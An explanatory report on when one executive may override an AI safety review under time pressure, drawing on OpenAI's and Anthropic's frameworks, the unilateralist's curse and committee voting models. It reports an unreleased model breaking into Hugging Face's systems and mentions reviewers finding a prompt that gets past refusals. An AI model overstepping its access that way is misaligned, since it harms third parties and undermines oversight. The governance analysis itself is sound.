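# Overriding the safety review of an AI deployment under time pressure: when one decision-maker is justified

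## What a safety review decides and what it means to override one

A safety review is an examination of an AI system's risks and safeguards that an organisation requires before it releases the system, opens it to more people or changes it. AI companies review new models this way, and hospitals, armed forces and public agencies have their own versions for systems whose failure could hurt someone. An override is a decision by one person or office to skip the review, or to replace or reverse its outcome. The hard cases arise when time is short. A thorough review can take weeks, and whoever has the power to set it aside may come to think that waiting does more harm than releasing the system. People disagree about who should hold that power, and some think nobody should hold it alone.

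### From evidence to decision

Suppose a company has trained a model that knows a lot of biology and wants to sell access to it. The reviewers start with what the model could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for reviewing its models for the gravest risks, describes one way to do this. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, since an attacker may well find a way around the refusals, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, can then ask for additional, slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release.

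Test scores are hard to interpret without a threshold fixed beforehand. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI sets one at the point where a model meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) make a known biological or chemical threat. Once a model passes that point, reviewers examine the safeguards. Staff list the ways harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse or restricting access, and report how well each safeguard works.

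Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Reviewers can't measure it directly, so they judge it from the reports and any expert advice they have sought. OpenAI asks them whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so two careful people could read the same file and disagree.

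The panel then makes a recommendation. It can support the release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions, such as a smaller set of users. Someone else makes the decision, which at OpenAI is the chief executive or a delegate. An executive who accepts the advice completes the review. One who releases the system against the advice, or before the panel has given any, overrides the review, even if the rules allow the executive to do so.

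The details above describe the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a series of reviews. A model must pass one to leave its sealed-off research environment for everyday use by OpenAI's own employees, and another before outsiders get it, so somebody might override a review at more than one point.

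An executive can also settle a release long before the formal decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the most advanced AI systems, points out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor. Most of those decisions are not overrides in the sense used here, but one that keeps a system out of review altogether is, because it bypasses the outcome a review would have reached.

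### How settled the rules are

Safety reviews have long been used in other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey of the literature on the most capable general-purpose systems, describes the procedure as a loop. An organisation compares the risk with criteria set in advance, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and then assesses the risk again. It releases the product only when the risk is acceptable. If the risk stays too high, the organisation halts the release or recalls a product already released.

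AI companies follow this unevenly. Some block release when a model reaches a capability threshold, while others add further safeguards at each threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often leave out the safety margin set out in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This margin is meant to cover tests that underestimate a model and safeguards that later fail. Companies also tend not to explain in their frameworks how to combine several risks. The survey leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should block the release of a model that is otherwise acceptable.

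The survey found even less about internal use, where a company's staff use a new model before anyone outside the company does. It cites researchers who suspect that many companies have few rules for deciding when to allow this. OpenAI's account of its staged reviews suggests that it now has some, but other companies may have no review to override.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management. The median overall score was 18%, but ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or above on their rules for go/no-go decisions. Even so, executives usually had the final say, and the researchers often could not tell who held a veto. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could check. The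 scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

If "acceptable" has no fixed meaning, an executive in a hurry can avoid overruling the reviewers by pressing them to interpret the word generously. The file will then show an ordinary approval.

An approval also doesn't prove that a system is safe. Some companies now prepare a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough to release in a given setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of and may create a false sense of safety. Reviews can be wrong, which is part of why it is hard to decide when overriding one is justified.

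### Releasing and stopping

A release override deploys a system or keeps it in use without the review's approval. A stop override halts or withdraws a system without waiting for the review. Two hypothetical cases show why they should be debated separately.

In the biology model example, the reviewers have found a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, and they want three more weeks. A rival announces a similar product, and the chief executive releases the model on a Friday. By Monday the prompt has spread across the internet. The company carries out a rollback, which means returning to the earlier version or withdrawing the system after release. The rollback takes an hour, but it can't remove the instructions for making a toxin that somebody copied over the weekend.

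Suppose a hospital uses software to sort chest scans so that radiologists see the urgent ones first. One night the duty manager notices several alarming scans near the bottom of the list and switches the software off without calling the review board. She is wrong about the software, because a display fault had reversed the order on one screen. The radiologists read scans in order of arrival for two days, and the queue gets longer until the software is switched back on.

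Her mistake lost the hospital service and time but could be undone, while the chief executive's was irreversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that for irreversible decisions, control exists only while someone can still prevent or limit the act. That is a reason to make it harder to get an override that releases a system than one that stops it. A person can consistently want one official to have the power to stop a system and no official to have the power to force its release.

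The asymmetry has exceptions. If one of those scans had shown a collapsed lung, reading them in order of arrival for two days might have killed the patient. The more people depend on a system, the closer the harm from wrongly stopping it comes to the harm from wrongly releasing it. A company can also limit the harm from a wrong release through staged release, giving the system to a small group first and widening access only if nothing goes wrong. This helps only while the company still controls the system. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, other people have copies that it can't withdraw.

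### Permitted overrides, breaches and fast-track reviews

Suppose the biology model was released that Friday with two of its three planned tests complete. The release date alone is not enough to tell whether anyone overrode the safety review.

If the usual reviewers decided that two tests were enough, looked at the results overnight and recommended release, they carried out a fast-track review, which is a shortened review by the usual reviewers, and nobody overruled them. If the chief executive released the model without them, under a rule that allows it, this was a permitted override. If a product manager without that authority released it, this was a breach of the rules, even if the reasons were good.

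OpenAI's framework allows the company's leadership to decide without the advisory group, lets any employee report a suspected violation, and provides a fast track for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. A launch date would not trigger the fast track.

A waiver is written permission from a designated official to depart from a named requirement, so it is narrower than a general power to override. A hospital might waive one test for one device while every other requirement stands. Both waivers and overrides can lead to an after-the-fact review, in which people who did not make the decision examine it once the urgency has passed. Rosenbacke and colleagues want this review to judge whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warnings in writing, rather than how the decision turned out. Judging by the outcome would make a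 lucky gamble look wise and a reasonable choice look reckless if it turned out badly.

Stelling and colleagues found that many companies' published rules leave it unclear who may veto a release. When an executive at one of these companies overrides the safety reviewers, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules allowed it.

### Emergencies and deadlines

Time pressure can come from an external emergency or a self-imposed deadline. In an emergency, harm grows while the decision is delayed. For example, attackers may be breaking into hospital networks through an unknown flaw that an unreviewed AI system could find and close, so each day of review means more hospitals hit. The organisation could move a self-imposed deadline, such as a launch date or a target set in response to a rival's release. The two kinds of pressure may feel the same to the people deciding, so a useful test is to ask who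 would be worse off if the decision were delayed by a week. In the hospital case it would be patients, while with a launch date it would mostly be the company.

This report classifies the pressure from a rival's release as self-imposed, following Rosenbacke and colleagues, who say that companies choose to build faster than anyone can check. Some people in the industry will find this unfair. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. But the company can choose to bear that loss, whereas the hospitals cannot choose to end the attack.

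Some urgent cases involve both competition and public safety. An executive may argue that a rival is about to release a more dangerous system and that the public would be safer with a better-guarded one already on the market. The claim about public safety needs its own evidence. The urgency of stopping a system is usually easier to classify, because the harm comes from the running system itself.

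### One decider or several

In a centralised arrangement, one person or office decides and others advise. The advisers may be numerous, expert and insistent, but they cannot block the decision.

There are three main alternatives to a single decision-maker. A committee can decide jointly. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions, according to the framework that Stelling and colleagues examined. Several people can each hold a veto, as in a rocket launch, where the controllers answer in turn and a single "no-go" halts the launch. Or the operators nearest the system can decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the andon cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment.

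An organisation can centralise some decisions about a system and not others. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for each consequential decision, because committees tend to dilute responsibility, but they also want a supervisor with the authority to stop a system. They add that a stop authority nobody has ever used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". An organisation might likewise leave release decisions to its chief executive and let any engineer on duty shut a system down.

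People who disagree about who should have the power to override a review tend to differ on four questions: how much harm delay causes and to whom, how well one person judges under pressure compared with a group that takes longer, whether the emergency is real or of the organisation's own making, and whether safeguards will catch a wrong decision before the harm is permanent. Those who believe that delay leads to deaths and that rollback works will be fairly comfortable with a single decision-maker, while those who suspect that most emergencies are just launch deadlines will want more than one person to be able to say no.

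## The case for letting the chief executive decide

The simplest answer to who may override a safety review is the chief executive. Reviewers give advice, and the chief executive makes the decision, sooner if time is short. Stelling and colleagues found that most AI companies already work this way on paper. OpenAI has written the arrangement down in enough detail to show how much power it gives one person.

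### What OpenAI's chief executive may do

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive has the final say over the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, including whether to accept the residual risk. The appendix also denies the group any power to "filibuster". Without that rule, the group could hold up a launch by never finishing its report, even though it has no veto.

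None of this lets the chief executive waive the standard itself. A model that reaches a threshold, such as the one OpenAI calls High for helping novices in biology, needs adequate safeguards before release. But the chief executive decides whether the safeguards are adequate, and so can release a model against the group's advice without claiming an emergency or asking for an exception. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 revision, objects that the standard's wording would fit a dangerous capability at any level.

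The chief executive also has considerable influence over the advice. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. It also provides the resources for work on safeguards. Changes to the framework follow the same procedure, in which the group recommends and leadership decides, so an executive who finds a rule inconvenient has a legitimate way to get it changed.

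The group makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. Otherwise, an executive could avoid a review by declaring that a system didn't need one. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, apart from some highly sensitive material. If a chief executive overrode the group, colleagues would probably know what it had advised.

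The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Appendix B does not require the chief executive to tell the board before a release, and sets no deadline for the board to review one afterwards.

Under OpenAI's fast track, the group processes a report urgently while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI's example is a change in its understanding of a model's safety, so it seems to have had in mind new dangers that call for tighter safeguards or a shutdown. It gives no example of an emergency that calls for a faster release. A chief executive who can already act without the group hardly needs the fast track to speed up a release.

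### A framework under revision

These rules may not last. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite them, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the existing document, most of which dates back to 2023.

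A new version doesn't seem to have taken effect. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists nine items from October 7 to November 9, 2026, and a new framework isn't among them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, also refers readers to Appendix B of the old framework for the details of who decides on a release. It adds that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes, and it commits the company not to release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures have reduced that risk. This commitment is less strict than it sounds, because somebody has to judge what is acceptable, and the reference to Appendix B gives that job to the chief executive.

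In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halt further development of any model at the Critical level, the higher of its two thresholds, until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, places the company's Astra model at that level for cybersecurity. The announcement includes a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI seems to have worked them out before updating the framework. People who favour executive discretion would expect this, because whoever writes the rules has to guess what later models will do, and somebody has to make decisions when the guess falls short.

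### When a rival releases first

If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, one clause in its framework lets it lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

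Suppose the company with the biology model trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors what users ask, and checks who they are. A rival then releases an equally capable model that is protected only by refusal training. The company might argue that its identity checks no longer achieve much, because anyone who fails them can use the rival's model. It could drop the checks, announce the change, and still have a better-protected model than the rival.

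The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A trick that fails against one company's model may work against the other's, so adding a second model can raise the overall risk even though the new model is the safer of the two. The first condition covers this only if somebody tests for it, which takes time.

The third condition is meant to prevent what OpenAI calls a race to the bottom on safety. If two companies both followed it and measured safeguards the same way, neither could drop below the other, and the loosening would stop almost at once. But they are unlikely to measure the same way, and each may sincerely believe that its own safeguards are stronger, in which case both can keep loosening them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is skeptical that OpenAI will stay above its rivals but welcomes the clause anyway, arguing that a public promise is better than none and that the clause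 might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

The clause is of limited use to an executive in a hurry. To confirm rigorously that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, the company has to study the rival's system, and it could hardly have done so if it answers a Thursday release with its own on Friday. If the company does meet the conditions, the reviewers apply the lower requirement and approve the release, so nobody has overridden them. The decision that matters is then the one to lower the requirement, which the usual procedure also gives to the chief executive.

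### Anthropic's outside trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its equivalent rules often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the ninth version since September 2023. An edition from before the latest rewrite provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, among other measures to implement the policy across the company. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could install at once, Anthropic undertook to act promptly to bring the interim risk down to an acceptable level until the full safeguards were in place. An executive in that position has some room for judgement but can't carry on without reducing the risk.

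Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its released models, and roadmaps with detailed safety goals. Anthropic (2026) gives a dated history of the changes, including two amendments from April that bear on who holds power. The first clarifies that the company can pause development whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it. Few people would object to executives having that discretion.

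The second gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. The trust can ask for an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must get the trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers and brief the trust regularly. A 2023 post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes a trust with five trustees and arrangements to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic. The trust was to elect a majority of the company's board within four years.

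This takes the choice of outside reviewers partly away from the executives, which OpenAI's Appendix B does not do for the advisory group. But it is a weaker check on a hurried release. Anthropic's summary of the amendment mentions no power to delay a release, and a trust that influences releases by electing directors will do so slowly.

### Why one person should decide

Alexander Hamilton made much of the case for a single decision-maker in 1788. In the seventieth of the *Federalist* essays, written to win support for the American constitution, he defended having one president instead of a council. He argued that one person acts more quickly and decisively than several and keeps secrets better. He also thought a plural executive hides its faults, because each member can blame the others and the public can't tell whom to punish.

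In the case of the hospitals under cyberattack, a chief executive can decide faster than a committee, which has to meet, read the file and argue. Two of its five members may want another test, and a third may want to see the result before voting. The attack continues in the meantime, although no member has taken responsibility for letting it continue. A chief executive who waits has at least chosen to do so and can be asked to explain that decision.

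I think deadlock does more damage than slowness. People can plan for a slow decision, but a committee that keeps asking for one more piece of evidence may never decide.

Defenders of the chief executive also argue that the reviewers consider only part of the decision. OpenAI's advisory group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It tries to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can, but nobody has asked it to weigh the harm from releasing a system against the harm from withholding it, including the harm to the hospitals. Somebody has to weigh the two, and the chief executive hears from the security staff, the lawyers, the customers and perhaps the government as well as from the reviewers. A veto would let the reviewers make the decision without much of that evidence.

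John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives a reason to let the decision-maker go beyond the rules. Legislators can't foresee everything, and they are often too slow or not in session when something happens. Locke therefore allowed rulers a "prerogative", a power to act for the public good where the law gives no direction, and sometimes even against the law. In his example, an official may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading to the next one, although the law protects the house. An AI company whose framework has no settled standard for its newest model is in a similar position, at least in a real emergency.

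Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, updated the argument in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive in an emergency, because the executive knows more and acts faster. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they add that elections and public opinion restrain a modern president more than legal checks do, and that a president who wants the public's trust has reason to accept limits voluntarily. A chief executive could likewise argue that wanting the public's trust gives him or her reason to publish a safety framework or let outsiders inspect the company's models.

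These writers all had public officials in mind, and the argument is somewhat weaker for a company. Hamilton wanted his single president to depend on the people, and Posner and Vermeule's president has to face voters. A chief executive answers to directors, investors and customers, who may not include the people a leaked toxin recipe would hurt.

Hamilton also limited his praise of speed to carrying decisions out. In a legislature, he wrote, quick decisions do more harm than good, because disagreement makes people deliberate. Deciding whether the public should bear the risk of an unreviewed system looks to me...

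 more like the work of a legislature. Switching off a system that has started to malfunction is plain execution, so Hamilton's case for one quick decision-maker fits a stop override better than a release override.

Locke's example has a similar limit, because the official who pulls down the house gains nothing from it, while a company usually gains from releasing its product. Locke also observed that good rulers could be the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors claimed the same powers and used them badly. Likewise, a chief executive who overrides a review once, for a good reason and with a good result, makes it easier for someone with a worse reason to override the next one.

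### The executive who picks the reviewers

Critics first object that the advisory group depends on the person it advises. Leadership decides every year whether to reappoint its members. Even without threats, a member who has objected to two launches can guess that a third objection might end their appointment, and a chief executive who dislikes delay can appoint people who rarely cause any. Open overrides may then be rare because the advice already favours release, so outsiders could learn little about the reviewers' independence from a record of few overrides.

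The same applies to the staff who run the tests. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, set up a dedicated Preparedness team alongside the advisory group (AGORA, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Either way, the framework makes leadership responsible for providing resources for the work, and an executive who controls the testers' budget can weaken a review without overriding it.

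A company's financial incentives can also favor launching too early. Suppose a company worth $40 billion could earn $50 million by launching a week early, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, four times the gain, so the company ought to wait. But it can't lose more than the $40 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $40 million, and the early launch looks profitable to it. The same gap appears whenever a disaster would cost far more than the company could pay, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

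Defenders can answer that reviewers are biased too, because they will hear for years about a harmful model they approved but seldom meet the people a useful model they blocked would have helped. This counts against giving reviewers the whole decision, but it doesn't show that the two biases cancel out. An overcautious reviewer delays the company and its customers, which in a true emergency may lead to deaths, but an overconfident chief executive can impose a permanent loss on people who had no part in the decision.

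In the security section of the same framework, however, OpenAI wants more than one person to approve changes to its critical infrastructure. One might expect at least as much care over releasing the model that runs on it. A second approver can catch a chief executive's honest mistakes, even if the usual reason for such security rules, protection against hacked accounts and disloyal employees, doesn't apply to a chief executive.

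Outside assessors could make up for some of the reviewers' dependence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements from November 2026 that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire what OpenAI calls "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Some of their findings will be public, which makes it harder for an executive to ignore a bad result quietly. But the work is meant to follow models and safeguards over longer periods, so an assessor halfway through a study has little to offer an executive who must decide by tonight. ITPro also mentions no power to block a release.

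### Whether the board could act in time

Defenders also reply that the chief executive doesn't have the last word. OpenAI's board may reverse any decision, and a chief executive who expects to explain an override to the directors has a reason to take the advisers seriously beforehand. The strength of that reason depends on the directors. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts, without much argument, that the company will do whatever its leadership wants, and doubts that the advisory group, the safety committee or the board would object and succeed. Anthropic's plan to have trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of its directors is one attempt to create a board that would object.

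Even a determined board needs time to reverse a release. Suppose the chief executive releases the biology model on a Friday afternoon against the reviewers' advice. A director hears about it on Saturday and asks for the reviewers' report, which arrives on Sunday. The directors meet on Monday evening, hear both sides and order a rollback, and engineers withdraw the model that night. This is very fast for a board, but the model has still been public for more than three days.

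Whether three days is too long depends on how the company released the system. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, withdrawing it cuts off every user. The same critique suggests that small-scale misuse of such models will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, so a board that acts within days might well prevent the worst harm. A would-be poisoner who copied some instructions on Saturday would keep them, but couldn't get more help from the model if the first attempt failed. If the company has published the weights, reversing the decision would have no effect, because people could keep running their own copies.

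The risks that the framework covers are also the hardest to correct later. One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger closely is that its harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. A board can still act between the release and the attack, but it cannot know how long it will have. If the model finds and exploits software flaws by itself, the board might have only hours.

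The directors could ask for a day's notice before any release that the reviewers oppose. That would let them stop the release before it happened, but it would also give them a veto, so the chief executive would no longer be deciding alone. In the hospital attack, waiting a day could do harm, which the directors could reduce by agreeing to answer within an hour or two.

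## The case that anyone may stop a release and no one may force it alone

Directors who can delay a release for even an hour have a veto. Some people would give a veto to more people, so that one official or any engineer on duty could stop a system, but would require several people to agree before anyone could override the safety review to release one.

Supporters of letting anyone stop a release, but no one force it alone, argue that a wrong release is often harder to undo than a wrong stop, and that even a well-meaning person can badly misjudge a new system.

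### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate a problem that arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if they all want what is best for everybody, the one who thinks most highly of the step will take it, and has probably overrated it.

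Let p be the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful step to be worth taking, and N the number of people who could take it alone. If their errors are independent, the chance that they all hold back is (1 - p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 - (1 - p)^N. If p is 20%, the chance that someone acts is 20% with one person, 36% with two and 67% with five, even though each person is no more likely to err. Some of the five may be too pessimistic about the step, but their caution makes no difference once someone else has acted.

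A company could create this problem by giving five executives the power to override a review, so that staff can always reach one of them, even on a Sunday night. If any of the five can release the biology model alone, the most optimistic of them in practice makes the decision.

Appointing a single decider removes the curse. Bostrom and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly rule that the tallest person decides and everyone else complies. Height is unrelated to enthusiasm, so the group no longer leans towards acting, and in their model of five people the rule avoids much of the loss. But nobody corrects the tallest person's mistakes, so in the example above wrong releases fall from 67% only to 20%. A chief executive may do worse, because the result assumes a decider with no bias towards acting, and companies usually gain from launching.

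The unilateralist's curse also applies across companies. If five companies have equally dangerous models and each leaves the decision to its chief executive, the most optimistic of the five executives determines whether the public is exposed to the danger. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem with national laws, since the country that rates a risky project most highly is the most likely to allow it.

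One reply is that sensible people would anticipate the problem. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online response to the argument, points out that somebody who is about to act alone should ask why nobody else has. The likely answer is that the others think it a bad idea, which is a reason to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that real people can reason this way. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should proceed whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people are able to act, each should wait until the estimate exceeds zero by a full standard deviation, the size of a typical error.

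*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including doctors, elected policymakers and AI researchers, who shared a goal but had different information. Participants usually acted alone too often, as the simple model predicts, even when others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this restrained them when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A chief executive who will personally take the blame may therefore be more careful than the model implies.

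Another online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, raises a historical objection. It emphasizes an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly support them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded better than those who failed, and that past societies may have been too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone partly corrected the opposite bias. That correction is less useful in a company that already wants to launch. The lone dissenter there is more likely to be an engineer who wants to stop the release, and a rule that anyone may stop it gives her the power to do so.

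### One yes or every yes

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1985) compare two arrangements in which fallible people choose projects. In what they call a polyarchy, two firms examine projects separately, and a project that one rejects can go to the other, so it needs only one approval. In a hierarchy, a lower office examines each project and passes the ones it approves to a higher office, which must approve them too.

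If each examiner approves a given project with probability a, the polyarchy accepts it with probability a(2 - a) and the hierarchy with probability a². The difference is 2a(1 - a), the chance that the two examiners disagree. The arrangements differ only over projects with mixed reviews, which a polyarchy accepts and a hierarchy rejects. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Which is better depends on whether a project with a mixed review is worth having on average.

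The possible harm from releasing a dangerous AI system is often far greater than the profit from an average launch, as when one reviewer of the biology model thinks the safeguards hold and the other has found a prompt that defeats them. But this doesn't apply to every decision. In an earlier version of their paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour a polyarchy to be more plausible. They were comparing whole economies, in which a firm that backs a bad product mostly loses its own money.

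Sah and Stiglitz also show that a rule letting either of two examiners veto a project selects the same projects as a rule requiring both to approve, provided that coordinating them takes no time or effort. That condition doesn't hold in an emergency. If one reviewer is on a plane, a rule that requires her approval holds up the release, while a rule that only lets her object allows it to go ahead. An organisation that wants several people to agree has to decide whether silence counts as approval.

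### Five reviewers

The same reasoning works for a committee that accepts a project once a fixed number of members approve. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses this case. For example, five reviewers might judge independently, each approving a bad system 20% of the time and rejecting a good one 20% of the time.

| Who must approve | Bad system released | Good system blocked |
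|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67% | 0.03% |
| One appointed reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Three of the five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of the five | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

The chance that all five reviewers wrongly approve a bad system is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. The chance that they all approve a good one is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so requiring unanimity blocks the other 67% of good systems. A majority errs when at least three of the five reviewers do, which happens 5.8% of the time. Majority rule therefore makes both kinds of mistake less often than a single decider, who errs 20% of the time, but it requires four more people's work.

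Requiring more than a majority prevents some wrong releases but causes more wrong refusals. If good and bad systems are equally common, then under Sah and Stiglitz's formula, majority rule is the best choice for these reviewers until a wrong release costs four times as much as a wrong refusal. Above that the company should require four approvals, and above 64 times it should require all five. If nine systems in ten are good, the two thresholds rise to 36 and 576. A disaster that did $200 billion of damage would cost 4,000 times as much as a late launch that lost $50 million, so unanimity makes sense for that kind of risk, but it would be far too strict for a model whose worst fault is giving bad restaurant advice.

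Agreement takes time as well. Sah and Stiglitz note that larger committees need more discussion, and that the amount grows faster with size if members talk in pairs. Five reviewers who each need ten minutes to explain their findings would need 200 minutes if each explained them separately to each of the others, but in one room they can finish in 50, which even a committee in a hurry can probably find.

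### When the reviewers aren't independent

These figures depend heavily on reviewers judging independently, which is unlikely at one company because they read the same test results and work for the same employer.

Suppose that a flawed test misleads all five reviewers 10% of the time, and that their other errors are independent, with each reviewer still wrong 20% of the time overall. A single reviewer still releases 20% of bad systems. Majority rule now releases 11%, up from 5.8%, and unanimity releases 10%, over 300 times as many as before. Requiring more signatures can't bring the figure below 10%, because every reviewer signs when the test is wrong. If a flawed test makes good systems look bad just as often, unanimity still blocks half of them, so the company keeps most of the delay despite losing most of the protection.

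Replacing one of the five signatures with a second test, run by different people with different methods, would help more than adding a sixth.

Shared loyalties can also weaken a second check. Boston College describes an experiment in which pairs of people watched a video and could jointly claim a $1 bonus if it malfunctioned. None of the videos malfunctioned, but 66% of pairs who supported the same candidate (Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump) claimed the bonus, compared with 54% of pairs who supported opposing candidates and 54% of people deciding alone. Claiming a dollar dishonestly is very different from approving a dangerous model, but the result suggests that adding a second person does not always make a decision more honest. Two executives with the same bonus target may encourage each other to approve a release.

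Reviewers also adjust to one another. When Sah and Stiglitz let examiners choose their own standards, those in a hierarchy chose lower ones than those in a polyarchy, because they knew someone else was checking. A reviewer with four colleagues may likewise read the file less carefully than one who works alone. *Pivotal Voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) argues that the chance to tip a group's decision skews juries and other votes, which is a reason to have reviewers write down their verdicts before hearing anyone else's.

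Under an old rule in the Talmud, the accused went free if every judge voted to convict, because unanimity suggested that the court had stopped looking for arguments in his favour. Rosenbacke and colleagues include the rule among fifty precedents for giving somebody the power to say no. A company needn't block every release that its reviewers approve unanimously, but it should be suspicious of five quick approvals for a system that nobody had time to test.

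### A named owner for every yes

Requiring several signatures is open to Hamilton's complaint that members of a group can avoid blame by pointing to one another. *Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, addresses this by separating the person who answers for a decision from the people who can stop it.

Control here means that identifiable people and institutions can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the act while that can still change the outcome. They must also be accountable for failing to do so when they should. A right to warn, audit or publish is not enough, and neither is a perfectly working off switch that nobody has the authority to press.

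Rosenbacke and colleagues ask any organisation that claims to have control to name the person who owns each decision and give the date the arrangement took effect. They also ask it to publish a number that outsiders can check and to show a stop that somebody has used, or tested under independent observation. They would accept an admission that nobody has stopped anything yet. They find the number of decisions changed after a challenge most informative, since frequent stops might mean either vigilant supervisors or careless earlier work.

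Before acting, the owner has to record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo it. The challenger should be somebody whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. A public summary names the owner, while the challengers' names stay with an independent supervisor so that a junior employee can object without being punished. In the biology model case, the chief executive would have had to answer the reviewers' warning about the prompt in writing before the Friday release, because an answer written on Monday would show only that somebody had raised the problem.

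The other half of Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal is a supervisor, an independent team inside each leading AI company. The team would have the same access as an employee and be paid from a fund that all the companies contribute to. It could halt actions on a short, published list, including the release of a model above a stated level of capability. The person who holds this power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

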